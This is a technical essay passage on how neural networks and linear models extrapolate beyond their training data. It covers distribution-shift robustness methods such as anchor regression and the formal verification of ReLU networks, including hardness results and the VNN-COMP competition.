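None of this means that trained networks behave arbitrarily outside their data. The training process favours some functions over others, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, worked out what this implies for ReLU networks. Take any direction v and move away from the origin along it, so that the input is t · v for larger and larger t. Their theorem states that for any further step h > 0,

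f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → β · h, as t → ∞

where β is a fixed slope that depends on the direction and on the training data. The network's output therefore approaches a straight line along each direction. To bring the slope to within ε of β, t has to be of the order of 1/ε.

For a single unit with weights w and bias b, the weighted sum at the input tv is t(w · v) + b. As t grows, b matters less and less, so the sign of the sum eventually stops changing and the unit stays either on or off. An ordinary ReLU network has a finite number of units, so it has to become linear eventually even without the theorem, which adds an estimate of how soon.

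The result applies to networks with one hidden layer, trained with squared loss in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. This is an idealization in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from random weights of a particular scale and learns in infinitely small steps. Training is then equivalent to kernel regression, a simpler method that predicts using a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and the training inputs. Real networks do not meet these conditions, so Xu and colleagues also ran experiments on networks of two and four layers, with various widths and training settings.

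They trained over 2,000 combinations of network and task. For each one they chose 5,000 random directions, started at the edge of the training range and recorded 100 outputs along each direction. They then fitted a straight line and calculated R-squared, the share of the variation in the outputs that the line accounts for. In more than 96% of cases it was above 0.99. (The main text says "always", but the appendix gives this figure.)

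This is good evidence that the outputs are nearly straight over long distances, but weaker evidence about inputs just outside the training data, because each line extended about ten times as far as the range parameter of the data. An output that stayed flat for the first tenth of such a line and then rose steadily would still have an R-squared of about 0.997. However, the plots of individual networks show the outputs straightening out soon after the data end.

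A straight continuation is wrong for most nonlinear rules. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots, even with 20,000 training examples available for each task. A network that learned x² between −1 and 1 and then continued with the slope at x = 1, which is 2, would give 19 instead of 100 at x = 10. With the right settings, the networks did extrapolate the sum of absolute values, |x₁| + … + |x_d|, which is nonlinear overall but linear along every direction from the origin.

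### Networks that level off

Later work has shown that linear growth depends on the architecture. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025), which also studies infinitely wide networks, examines layer normalization, a common operation that rescales the values inside a layer to a standard average and spread. It proves that, without layer normalization, there is always some training set for which a ReLU network's output, averaged over random initial weights, grows without limit as the input moves away from the training data. If the network has even one normalization step, anywhere, the average output stays within a fixed limit for every input.

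Ziomek and colleagues trained networks of ordinary size on data that followed a sine, a straight line or a quadratic curve. Beyond the training data, the plain ReLU network continued in a straight line in all three cases, while the networks with layer normalization soon levelled off. Levelling off could prevent dangerous extremes, and they give the example of a robot arm whose controller applies a huge voltage because it receives brighter images than it did in training. But a bounded output can still be wrong, and the plain network is better if the true rule is a straight line.

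The guarantee also depends on how the network is trained. The same paper proves that some networks with layer normalization fit the training data as well as possible but have unbounded outputs. Training in the idealized regime does not produce such networks.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs often approach a constant, which tends to be close to the best guess possible without looking at the input. For a diagnostic program trained on data in which 10% of patients were ill, that guess would be a 10% chance of illness for every unrecognizable image. This is consistent with the theorem for ReLU networks, because a constant is a straight line with a slope of 0, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that slope. A network that reverts to such a guess is less likely to be confidently wrong,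 but its answer is still of no use to a patient whose image it cannot interpret.

### Why a ReLU network needs data in every direction

ReLU networks can extrapolate a linear rule, but they need more varied data to do so than a linear model does, even though they also continue in straight lines.

Suppose the right answer is always 3x. A linear model f(x) = wx needs one example, such as x = 1 and y = 3, to determine w. Now take a simple ReLU network with two units:

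f(x) = a · max(0, x) − b · max(0, −x)

A simple nonlinear model might output ax for positive x and bx for negative x. If every training example has a positive x and an output of 3x, the examples determine that a is 3, but b could be anything, however many examples there are. Training will still give b some value, but nothing in the data makes that value 3.

To determine its weights, a linear model with d features and no constant needs d examples, none of which is a weighted sum of the others (full-rank data). Such data are enough even if every feature is positive in every example. For ReLU networks in the NTK regime, Xu and colleagues prove that 2d examples are enough to learn a linear rule if they consist of d inputs at right angles to each other and the same inputs with their signs reversed. With randomly drawn examples, their result requires a training distribution that reaches in every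 direction from the origin. The network then approaches the correct linear rule everywhere as the number of examples grows.

Their experiments support this. Networks that learned a linear rule from data in all directions had small errors well outside the training range. The errors were much larger when some features were only positive or only negative in training, or when one feature never varied. Missing combinations of features have a similar effect. If camels appear only in deserts in the training pictures, the network has no data in the direction of a camel on grass and may extrapolate wrongly there, even if the underlying rule is simple.

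### New combinations of familiar features

Some nonlinear models do come with guarantees for combinations that never occurred in training. Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, consider models of the form

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_k(x_k)

where each fᵢ is an arbitrary function of one feature or of a small group of features. The effect of brightness, say, can follow any curve, but it can't depend on features outside its own group. They prove that such models can extrapolate to a new distribution under two conditions:

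- **Stable marginals:** the distribution of each feature or group, taken by itself, changes little between training and use. The way in which they occur together may change much more.
- **Well-conditioned covariance:** the features vary sufficiently independently in training. Roughly, no feature is almost a weighted sum of the others.

The covariance matters because models that fit the training data equally well can disagree once the inputs stop varying together. For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in training and the right answer is x₁. The models f(x) = x₁ and f(x) = x₂ both fit the training data perfectly, but at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first gives the right answer, 1, and the second gives 0.

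The theorem does not cover values of a single feature that never occurred in training. It also excludes interactions between groups, so it applies to the steering program above only if darkness and rain belong to the same group. In that case their joint distribution must not change much, so rainy nights have to be about as common in training as in use. Dong and Ma call their assumptions "stylized", but they believe theirs was the first result to cover nonlinear models without limiting how much more often any given input can occur in use than in training.

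Where features do interact, extrapolation requires an assumption about how they interact. Suppose a score is 2 for a car by day, 3 for a car at night and 4 for a bicycle by day. If the effects add, a bicycle at night scores 3 + 4 − 2 = 5. If they multiply, it scores 3 · 4 / 2 = 6. If they can interact in any way, it could have any score.

*Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift* (Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang, 2023) generalizes the multiplicative case to sums of many products. A large table with objects in the rows and lighting conditions in the columns can be divided into four blocks. Under the paper's conditions, one can fill in the fourth block from the other three. The most important condition is that the block of familiar objects in familiar lighting already contains every factor that matters in the missing block. In the small example, if the score for a car by day were 0, one could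 not calculate the missing score, because that requires dividing by the car's daytime score.

Medical researchers face this problem when they know the effects of single drugs and want to predict the effect of several together. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, show that data on one drug at a time can be enough, if random variation enters before the nonlinearity. In the simplest case,

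y = g(β · x + noise)

The noise moves the sum inside g over a wider range than the single doses alone would. The spread of outcomes at each dose therefore shows the shape of g at values that could otherwise be reached only by combining drugs. This idea comes from an earlier method, *Engression* (2023), which did not deal with combinations. The proof requires the output to always rise or always fall as the noise increases. It fails if the noise is only added to the output at the end. Šola and colleagues report good predictions on real drug combinations, but acknowledge that their neural network does not enforce all of their theorem's assumptions.

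For images, how much of the input a shift affects may matter more than how extreme the shift is. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the shift leaves everything relevant to the right answer unchanged. It proves that recognition then remains possible under any degree of change if the shift affects only a limited part of the image, such as the background when a cow is shown on the moon. If a shift can affect every pixel, as a new camera angle does, the classes must be clearly distinct and the change must stay moderate, since a cat seen from behind may look like some other animal.

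### Building in the right nonlinearity

A network that extrapolates in straight lines can still handle a nonlinear task if somebody builds the nonlinear step into it, so that only a linear step remains to be learned. Xu and colleagues demonstrate this with the length of the shortest route through a network of roads. A classic algorithm repeatedly updates the distance from the starting point to each junction u:

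distance(u) = the smallest value of [ distance(v) + length of road from v to u ], over all neighbours v

The only nonlinear operation in finding the shortest route through a road network is taking the smallest value. Researchers trained graph neural networks to do this task. These networks pass information between connected points and usually add up what arrives at each one. A network that adds has to learn the minimum from examples, and it extrapolated poorly. When the researchers replaced the sum with a minimum, the trainable part only had to learn an addition, and the network also did well on larger road networks and longer roads than those in its training data.

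The training data still had to be varied. In a related task, the network had to find the largest number of connections at any point in a graph, and the researchers built the maximum operation into the network. It learned from graphs with 20 to 30 points and worked on graphs with 50 to 100. But its errors were higher when every point in the training graphs had the same number of connections, as in a ring.

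One can also build the nonlinearity into the inputs. To help a network predict how planets or stars move under gravity, Xu and colleagues gave it a new input for each pair of objects, the mass of one divided by the square of the distance between them, together with the direction. This added no information, because the network could in principle have calculated it from the masses and positions. The new input made little difference within the training range but greatly improved predictions for unfamiliar masses and distances.

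The right inputs are not enough if the model doesn't use them in the right way. Aguilar and colleagues trained models on 1,881 real planets close to their stars and tested them on 481 planets further out. The task was to predict the time a planet takes to complete an orbit. Kepler's third law makes this linear in logarithms:

log(period) = 1.5 · log(distance) − 0.5 · log(mass of the star) + constant

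On the distant planets, a neural network with the plain distance and mass as inputs had an error of 79.0%, and one with their logarithms still had an error of 60.9%. A linear model with the same logarithms had an error of 3.8%, and the two exponents it found were 1.493 and −0.493. On the nearby planets, both models with logarithms had errors just over 4%.

For images there is rarely such a formula, but partial knowledge can help. The same researchers trained a network to find tumours in stained tissue from three hospitals. Its AUC was 0.998 at those hospitals and 0.754 at a new one that used different staining. Converting all the images to a common stain, using a physical model of how dyes absorb light, raised the AUC at the new hospital to 0.984. The physics may not have been essential, since standardizing the colours of each image worked about as well (0.987). A fixed, random change of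 colours lowered the AUC from 0.754 to 0.631.

Wrong assumptions can also increase errors outside the training range. In an artificial task with four repeating features that interacted, the right choice was to replace all four with their sines and cosines. When Aguilar and colleagues replaced only some of them, the errors outside the training range were between 0.50 and 0.60, compared with 0.35 for a network that received the raw features. In another version, they set the frequency of the waves 10% too low. This raised the error outside the training range from 0.008 to 0.258 but lowered the error inside it from 0.008 to 0.004, so a developer who only had test data from inside that range would have preferred the wrong frequency.

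## Are linear models more robust?

A linear model did far better on the distant planets than a neural network with the same inputs, but it had the right inputs for a law that holds for every planet. In other situations, a linear model can do much worse than a flexible one when conditions change.

### When it helps to leave out the curvature

Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, prove that a linear model can be the better choice even if the true relation is nonlinear. They split the average right answer for an input x into a linear part ℓ and a nonlinear remainder g, both in training (P) and in use (Q):

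average answer under P = ℓ(x) + g_P(x)  
average answer under Q = ℓ(x) + g_Q(x)

Their Proposition 1 assumes that:

- the inputs have the same distribution in training and in use;
- the linear part ℓ stays the same;
- the remainders contain nothing that a linear function could capture (the average product of a remainder and any linear function is 0);
- the random variation around the average answer is zero on average for every input.

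Now compare a linear model that has learned ℓ perfectly with a flexible model that has learned ℓ + g_P perfectly. In use, the linear model misses g_Q, and the flexible model is off by g_Q − g_P. With squared error as the loss, and N for the random variation that no model can predict,

R_Q(linear) = average of g_Q² + N  
R_Q(flexible) = average of (g_Q − g_P)² + N

Expanding the square and subtracting gives

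R_Q(flexible) − R_Q(linear) = S · (1 − 2A)  
S = average of g_P²  
A = average of (g_P · g_Q), divided by S

S is the size of the nonlinear part that the flexible model learned, and A measures how much of that part carries over to the new setting. A is 1 if all of it carries over, 0 if none of it does, and negative if it reverses. The linear model has the lower error whenever A is below ½.

Suppose S is 1. If A is 0.3, the flexible model's error is 0.4 higher than the linear model's. If A is 0.8, it is 0.6 lower. For example, if the curve keeps its shape but shrinks to 0.3 of its old height, the linear model misses 0.3 of the old curve and the flexible model adds 0.7 too much. Squaring these gives 0.09 and 0.49, a difference of 0.4. On test data from the old setting, the flexible model's error is lower by 1 whatever A is, so an ordinary test can't show which model to prefer.

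With limited data, both models also have estimation errors, and the flexible model's are often larger. If these errors add 0.3 more to the flexible model's average squared error than to the linear model's, the threshold for A rises from 0.5 to 0.65. This calculation needs a further assumption about how the estimation errors line up with the true curves, which Lin and colleagues themselves call strong.

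A curve learned in one setting might fail to carry over to another because models often use what was recorded as a cue for something that wasn't. For example, if a hospital repeats a blood test only after an alarming result, three or more tests suggest a very ill patient. A flexible model can learn that threshold, but it doesn't indicate illness in a hospital that repeats every test daily. Imperfect measurement also makes curves harder to learn. If a recorded value has a correlation of 0.5 with the patient's true state, and both are normally distributed, the linear component of the relation between that state and the outcome shrinks to a half of its size, the quadratic component to a quarter and the cubic component to an eighth.

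Lin and colleagues report no experiments of their own. They cite a 2019 review of clinical prediction studies, in which machine learning did not consistently outperform logistic regression, a linear method for yes-or-no questions. This result fits their argument, but it doesn't show that unstable curvature was the reason.

### When a straight line fails

The proposition assumes that the inputs keep the same distribution. If they don't, a linear model can fail even though the right answer for every input stays the same. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the example of y = x² plus random noise. The best line depends on where the training inputs lie:

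| Training inputs, evenly spread | Best line | Its prediction at x = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| from 0 to 1 | x − 1/6 | 2.33 |
| from −1 to 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| from −1 to 0 | −x − 1/6 | −2.67 |

The true value at 2.5 is 6.25. Between 0 and 1, the line x − 1/6 stays within 0.17 of the curve, so it would look quite good in a test there. A ReLU network that learned the curve between 0 and 1 and then continued with the slope at 1 would predict 4 at 2.5, which is also wrong but closer than the prediction of any of the three lines.

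*Models as Approximations II* (2016) proves that the slope of the best linear fit depends on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the true relation is nonlinear. Two studies of the same nonlinear relation can therefore find different slopes because they covered different ranges of inputs. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) notes that a narrow range makes a linear model look more accurate than it is, because almost any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance.

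A linear model can also learn a linear relation that later stops holding. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Doctors give them to severely ill patients, so patients who receive them die more often. This link can change with a hospital's treatment policy, and a linear model would learn it as readily as a neural network.

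### Models between the two extremes

Developers can also use models that allow only limited curvature. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested a model that adds up smooth curves for single features and smooth surfaces for pairs of features. They searched the interior of each of 40 datasets for a connected region that was difficult for models, removed it from the training data, and tested on it. The additive model lost less accuracy there than LightGBM, a popular method that combines many decision trees (p = 0.006). The comparison did not include a purely linear model, and a gap in the middle of the data is a milder problem than inputs beyond its edge.

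*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports experiments that varied how strongly further training of CLIP, a large pretrained image model, favoured simple functions. On photographs from wildlife cameras, a stronger preference for simplicity improved average performance by 4.8% to 9.9% in relative terms, with gains on both familiar and shifted data. All these models were still highly nonlinear, so the result supports favouring simpler functions more than it supports using linear models.

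### Small changes that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it because the network is too linear. Others had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

If a linear model has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 1 or −1, changing every input by 0.01 can raise its output by 10. This happens when each change has the same sign as its weight, so that each one raises the output by 0.01. No single input changes noticeably, and the effect grows with the number of inputs.

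Natural changes rarely match the signs of the weights like this. If the signs of the 1,000 changes are random, the output typically changes by about 0.3. If a camera makes every pixel 0.01 brighter, the output changes by 0.01 times the sum of the weights. That change is 0 if half of the weights are positive and 10 if all of them are.

Goodfellow and colleagues first tried this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. When they changed each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. On all ten digits, changes of the same size made a linear classifier misclassify 99.9% of the images and a nonlinear network 89.4%. After training on altered images, a larger version of the network misclassified 17.9%. A linear model can't learn this resistance in the same way, because it can't keep its output constant around each training example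 and still give different outputs for different examples.

The linearity argument is disputed as an explanation of why neural networks fail. According to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), Tanay and Griffin showed that some linear classification tasks do not have the problem. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the linear pieces that a network passes through as an image changes. It found that an image and its altered version lay on different pieces, although they should lie on the same piece if the linear explanation were right. The network also switched pieces more often when the image changed in the harmful direction than when it changed in a random one.

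A newer account, *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), observes that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and a small change can affect many at once. The paper presents this overlap as a sufficient but not necessary cause of such failures. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the evidence from deep networks is more indirect than the evidence from small artificial models.

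None of this affects the arithmetic for linear models. If each input can change by at most ε, then

largest change in the output = ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

A linear model may be fragile, but anyone who knows its weights can compute its worst case with a short calculation. In the example with 1,000 inputs, a decision is safe if the score is more than 10 away from the cut-off. A neural network may withstand larger changes, but finding its exact worst case can take an enormous amount of computation.

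### Anchor regression

For some distribution shifts, too, one can calculate the worst case of a linear model and train the model to keep it small. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, developed a method for data from several sources, such as different hospitals. The anchor is a variable that records where the data came from. For each hospital, the method takes the average of the right answers minus the predictions, with positive and negative errors cancelling out. It then looks for the linear model with the smallest

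average squared error + (γ − 1) · average of (mean error in the patient's hospital)²

If γ is 1, this is ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a line. A larger γ penalizes models whose predictions are systematically too high in one hospital and too low in another.

This sum equals the largest average squared error that the model can have under shifts that go in the same directions as the differences between the training hospitals and are up to √γ times as large. The theorem behind this guarantee assumes that all the relations are linear and stay the same, and that a change of hospital only adds constants to the variables.

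One of their examples works well in medical terms. Let x be the dose of a drug, y an outcome, and H the severity of the illness, which nobody recorded. Two hospitals have different policies, so that A is 1 in one and −1 in the other:

x = A + H + noise  
y = x + 2H + noise

H and the two noise terms are independent and have a variance of 1. One unit of the drug raises the outcome by 1, but a high dose is also a sign of severe illness, so ordinary least squares gives a slope of 1.67. If the policy at a new hospital shifts doses by t instead of A, a model that predicts b · x has an average squared error of

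(1 − b)² · t² + (1 − b)² + (3 − b)² + 1

| Method | Slope b | Error at t = 1, as in training | Error at t = 2.24 | Error at t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 1.67 | 3.67 | 5.44 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.10 | 4.43 | 6.06 |
| True effect of the drug | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Anchor regression with γ = 5 has the smallest possible worst-case error for shifts of up to √5, or about 2.24. It is less accurate than ordinary least squares under the training conditions, and the true effect predicts better for very large shifts. But if the new hospital's patients are more severely ill and its policy is average (t = 0), the true effect (a slope of 1) gives the largest error of the three predictors, because it does not use the dose as information about severity.

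Londschien and colleagues applied the method to data from 400,000 intensive care patients in nine databases on three continents. They also built a nonlinear version from decision trees, but it has no comparable guarantee. For predictions of creatinine, a measure of kidney function, the tree version reduced the average squared error by about 1% on four of the databases and by about 3% on data from a Chinese children's hospital. These gains are small, but matching them would have taken about twice as many local patients for some databases. For the children's hospital, a model trained on fewer than 100 of its own patients did as well as models trained on the large outside databases.

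Choosing γ is also hard in practice. Londschien and colleagues left out one training database at a time, trained on the others, and picked the γ that gave the best predictions on the database left out. This usually gave a γ between 1 and 4, which was too small for the hospitals that differed most from the training data.

### Shifts in new directions

Anchor regression protects only against the kinds of differences that occur between the training sources. In *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) study shifts in new directions, which don't occur between those sources. Several linear rules can then fit all the training data but imply different worst-case errors, so the data narrow down the worst-case error but don't determine it. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang therefore look for the model that performs best under the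 least favourable of these rules.

Suppose all the training hospitals use a second drug in the same way, and a new hospital uses more of it. Because of hidden factors such as severity, the training data do not reveal the drug's true effect. Let C be the largest size that this effect could have, b the weight that the model gives to the drug, and s the size of the shift. The new shift can then add up to

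s² · (C + |b|)²

to the average squared error. If C is 1, b is 0.5 and s is 2, this comes to 9. If the model ignores the drug, so that b is 0, it comes to 4. No method can guarantee less than s² · C² of added error, so the best achievable worst case gets steadily worse as the shift grows. For large enough shifts in new directions, it is best to ignore those directions completely, although this makes the model less accurate in familiar conditions. For smaller ones, the best model still uses part of the information.

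Kostin and colleagues tested this on 28 tasks in which a model predicts the activity of one gene from that of three others. The training data came from unaltered cells and from cells in which one of the three genes was knocked out. When the test cells had the same gene knocked out, anchor regression was among the best methods. When some test cells had a different gene knocked out, the method that allowed for shifts in new directions did best. Anchor regression then did worse than ordinary least squares, so a method that guards against the wrong set of shifts can predict less accurately than one that guards against none.

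### An extension to nonlinear models

In *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning*, Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025) tried to obtain a similar guarantee for nonlinear relations. Their method first trains an encoder, a neural network that reduces each input to a few hidden variables, and then fits a linear model to these variables using a method closely related to anchor regression. They proved that the resulting model has the smallest worst-case squared error of any function, linear or not, for shifts up to a stated size. To their knowledge, no earlier method of this kind had such a guarantee in nonlinear settings.

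The proof still relies on linearity, but now in the relations between the hidden variables and the answer. It also assumes that a shift only adds something to the hidden variables, and that on average it affects the answer only through them. The noise and the shifts must have distributions of a certain symmetric type, such as the normal distribution. The encoder must recover the true hidden variables up to a linear transformation and a constant, which is hard to check because nobody observes these variables. The guarantee is also stated in terms of the size of a shift in the hidden variables, so a user can't work out from it how much darker an image may become.

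In simulations, the method still worked well when the shifts lacked the required symmetric distribution. Sola and colleagues also used it to predict one gene's activity from that of nine others. They trained it on 11,485 unaltered cells and ten smaller sets of cells, each with one of these genes disturbed. On cells with disturbances to other genes, it generally had lower errors than an ordinary neural network and one trained by invariant risk minimization, which looks for relations that hold in every training environment. The researchers did not compare it with anchor regression on the original inputs, so the results do not show how much the nonlinear encoder adds to a robust linear model.

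## What can be proved about a trained neural network?

For a linear model, a short sum gives the largest change in the output over an infinite set of inputs. Testing can't do the same for a neural network, because a unit may switch on or off between any two tested inputs. The alternative is verification, a mathematical proof that a trained network satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. The proof does not depend on how often each input occurs, so it still holds after any shift that keeps the inputs inside the set. Finding the proof and describing the right set are both difficult.

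### Verification queries

A verification query consists of a network, a set of inputs and a property that the outputs must have. Many queries concern a single image. The set then contains every image whose pixels all differ from the original by at most some small amount ε, and the property is that the correct class keeps the highest score. The program that handles the query, called a verifier, gives one of three answers:

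- proved;
- refuted, together with an input that breaks the property (a counterexample);
- unknown, usually because time ran out or the calculation was too rough.

A network with two units is small enough to verify by hand. Write ReLU(z) for the larger of 0 and z, and let

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for x from −1 to 1

The required property is that f(x) stays above −0.5. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity:

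ReLU(x + 1) lies between 0 and 2  
ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1  
f(x) lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2

The lower bound of −1 is below −0.5, so the calculation neither proves nor refutes the property. It combined the lowest value of the first unit, at x = −1, with the highest value of the second, at x = 1, but no single x produces both.

The second unit switches on at x = 0, so it helps to treat the two sides separately:

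| Range of x | ReLU(x + 1) | ReLU(x) | Bounds on f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |

The lower bound is now 0 in both halves, which proves the property for every x in the range.

Each split of this kind can double the work. If a network has 30 units that might be on or off, there are up to 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. Many of these may be impossible. With one input and one hidden layer, for example, 30 units can switch at no more than 30 points, which leaves at most 31 cases. But the number of possible cases rises quickly with more inputs and layers.

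### How hard verification can be

Finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but finding one is at least as hard as solving any other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody knows a method that solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case, and most experts believe none exists. Katz and colleagues published a proof of NP-completeness in 2017 in the paper that introduced Reluplex, an early verifier. Sälzer and Lange later repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer.

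A construction by Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a logic puzzle with many statements, each true (1) or false (0), and m conditions. Each condition requires at least one of three things to hold, such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false". If a, b and c are 1 for the parts that hold and 0 for the others, four ReLU units can represent the condition:

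⅔ · [ ReLU(a − ½) + ReLU(b − ½) + ReLU(c − ½) ] − ReLU( (a + b + c)/3 − ⅓ )

| Parts that hold | First three units | Fourth unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

A network that adds up these results for all m conditions can output m/3 only if all the conditions can hold at once. Allowing inputs between 0 and 1 doesn't change this, because rounding them never lowers the output. A verifier that can always determine whether the output stays below m/3 can therefore solve any of these puzzles, which are NP-complete.

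Soltanalian proves that adding a little random noise to the weights doesn't make such carefully built networks easy to verify. Random noise does make hard cases easy for the simplex method, a standard optimization algorithm that is fast in practice but slow in the worst case. Suppose there are 1,000 conditions, and either all of them can hold at once or at least a tenth must always fail. Telling which is already NP-hard. The network's highest output is 333 in the first case and at most 300 in the second, so a threshold halfway between them leaves a margin of almost 17 on either side. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1/2,048 on every weight and constant moves the output by at most about 9 on average, and it almost never changes the answer. An exact verifier that was fast on average for every network with such noise would therefore solve NP-complete problems quickly.

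Using few inputs doesn't remove the difficulty either. For a network with d inputs, n units in each hidden layer and ℓ layers including the output layer, the number of linear pieces is at most of the order of

n^((ℓ − 1) · d)

With 100 units per layer and five inputs, this is 10¹⁰ for one hidden layer and 10²⁰ for two. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) prove that going through all the pieces is essentially the fastest method that works for every network. Their proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about the minimum time any algorithm needs to solve certain logic problems. They also show that the problem is NP-hard for networks with a single input if the number of layers can grow.

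The Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change as the input changes, is no easier to find. According to Froese and colleagues, calculating it exactly is NP-hard for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, and with two hidden layers even estimating it within a fixed factor is NP-hard.

This remains true of networks that are easy in other respects. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, study networks of the form

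f(x) = ReLU(a₁ · x) + … + ReLU(a_n · x)

These functions are convex, or bowl-shaped, so an algorithm that moves downhill will find the lowest output. The Lipschitz constant is harder to find. It is the length of the longest vector that one can make by adding some of the weight vectors a₁ to a_n. With the three vectors (3, 0), (0, 4) and (−2, 0), the longest sum leaves out the last vector and has length 5. With 30 vectors there are again about a billion choices. The paper proves that finding the best one is NP-complete. Rough estimates are practical when there are few inputs, but the computation needed for greater precision increases steeply with the number of inputs.

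These results all concern the hardest networks of each kind, and Soltanalian explicitly doesn't claim that typical trained networks are hard. In practice, several things make a query easier. If the set of inputs is small, most units may stay on or stay off throughout, so the verifier doesn't need to split them. If the correct class scores far above the others, a rough bound is enough for a proof. If the property is false, it may have many counterexamples, and the verifier has to find only one.

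### Bound propagation with branch and bound

Most of the leading verifiers use straight lines instead of intervals. If the input z of a ReLU unit lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above 0, then

α · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u · (z − l) / (u − l)

for any slope α from 0 to 1. In the example above, x + 1 is never negative, so ReLU(x + 1) is simply x + 1. For ReLU(x), l is −1 and u is 1, so the upper line is (x + 1)/2. Therefore

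f(x) ≥ (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2 ≥ 0

This proves the property without any split because the lines express both units in terms of the same x. In a deeper network, the verifier substitutes such lines layer by layer until it has a linear bound in terms of the inputs. It can then find the worst case over the whole set with the same short calculation as for a linear model. The verifier can choose the slopes α, and a good choice gives tighter bounds. In the example, the upper bound on f(x) is 2 with α = 0 and 1 with α = 1.

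Lines are not always enough. Consider

h(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.5), for x from −1 to 1

Its true minimum is 0, but the best lines only show that h(x) is at least −0.5. If the property requires h(x) to stay above −0.1, the verifier has to split. When the first unit is off (x below 0), the second is off too and h(x) is exactly 0. When the first unit is on (x from 0 to 1), its output is x. The input of the second unit now lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so its upper line becomes x/2, and

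h(x) ≥ x − 2 · (x/2) = 0

Branch and bound repeats this procedure. The verifier calculates bounds for a case and closes the case if they prove the property. Otherwise it looks for a real counterexample, and if it finds none, it splits the case in two, either at a unit or by dividing the range of an input. The property is proved once every case is closed. Closing a case also settles all the smaller cases within it, so the verifier may need only a few thousand cases out of a possible billion. Graphics processors can handle many of them at once.

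### The verification competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on seven verifiers and 25 sets of queries. Each verifier ran on a rented computer of about the same cost, with a time limit for each query, such as 100 seconds. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, and a wrong answer lost 150.

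The winner was α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, followed by NeuralSAT from George Mason University and PyRAT from the French research institute CEA-List. On the 16 main sets, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 queries, or 95%. However, 1,080 of these queries concerned two very small networks that classify sentences. The results for some other sets show more of the range:

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
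|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warnings for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Checking generated road images | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 100% |
| Small images, vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62.5% |
| Small images, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% |
| Small images, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 87.5% |
| Large photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 100% |

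The ACAS Xu queries show the progress in verification. When researchers first posed them, some took days to solve and others never finished. In 2025, three verifiers solved all 186, with a limit of about two minutes per query.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The networks for road images have up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary in each query. VGG16 is larger, but some of its 18 queries allow only a single pixel to change. Vision transformers are much smaller, but they contain operations other than ReLU, such as the softmax function, which turns scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Lines fit these operations less closely than they fit ReLU, and splitting a unit does not make them linear.

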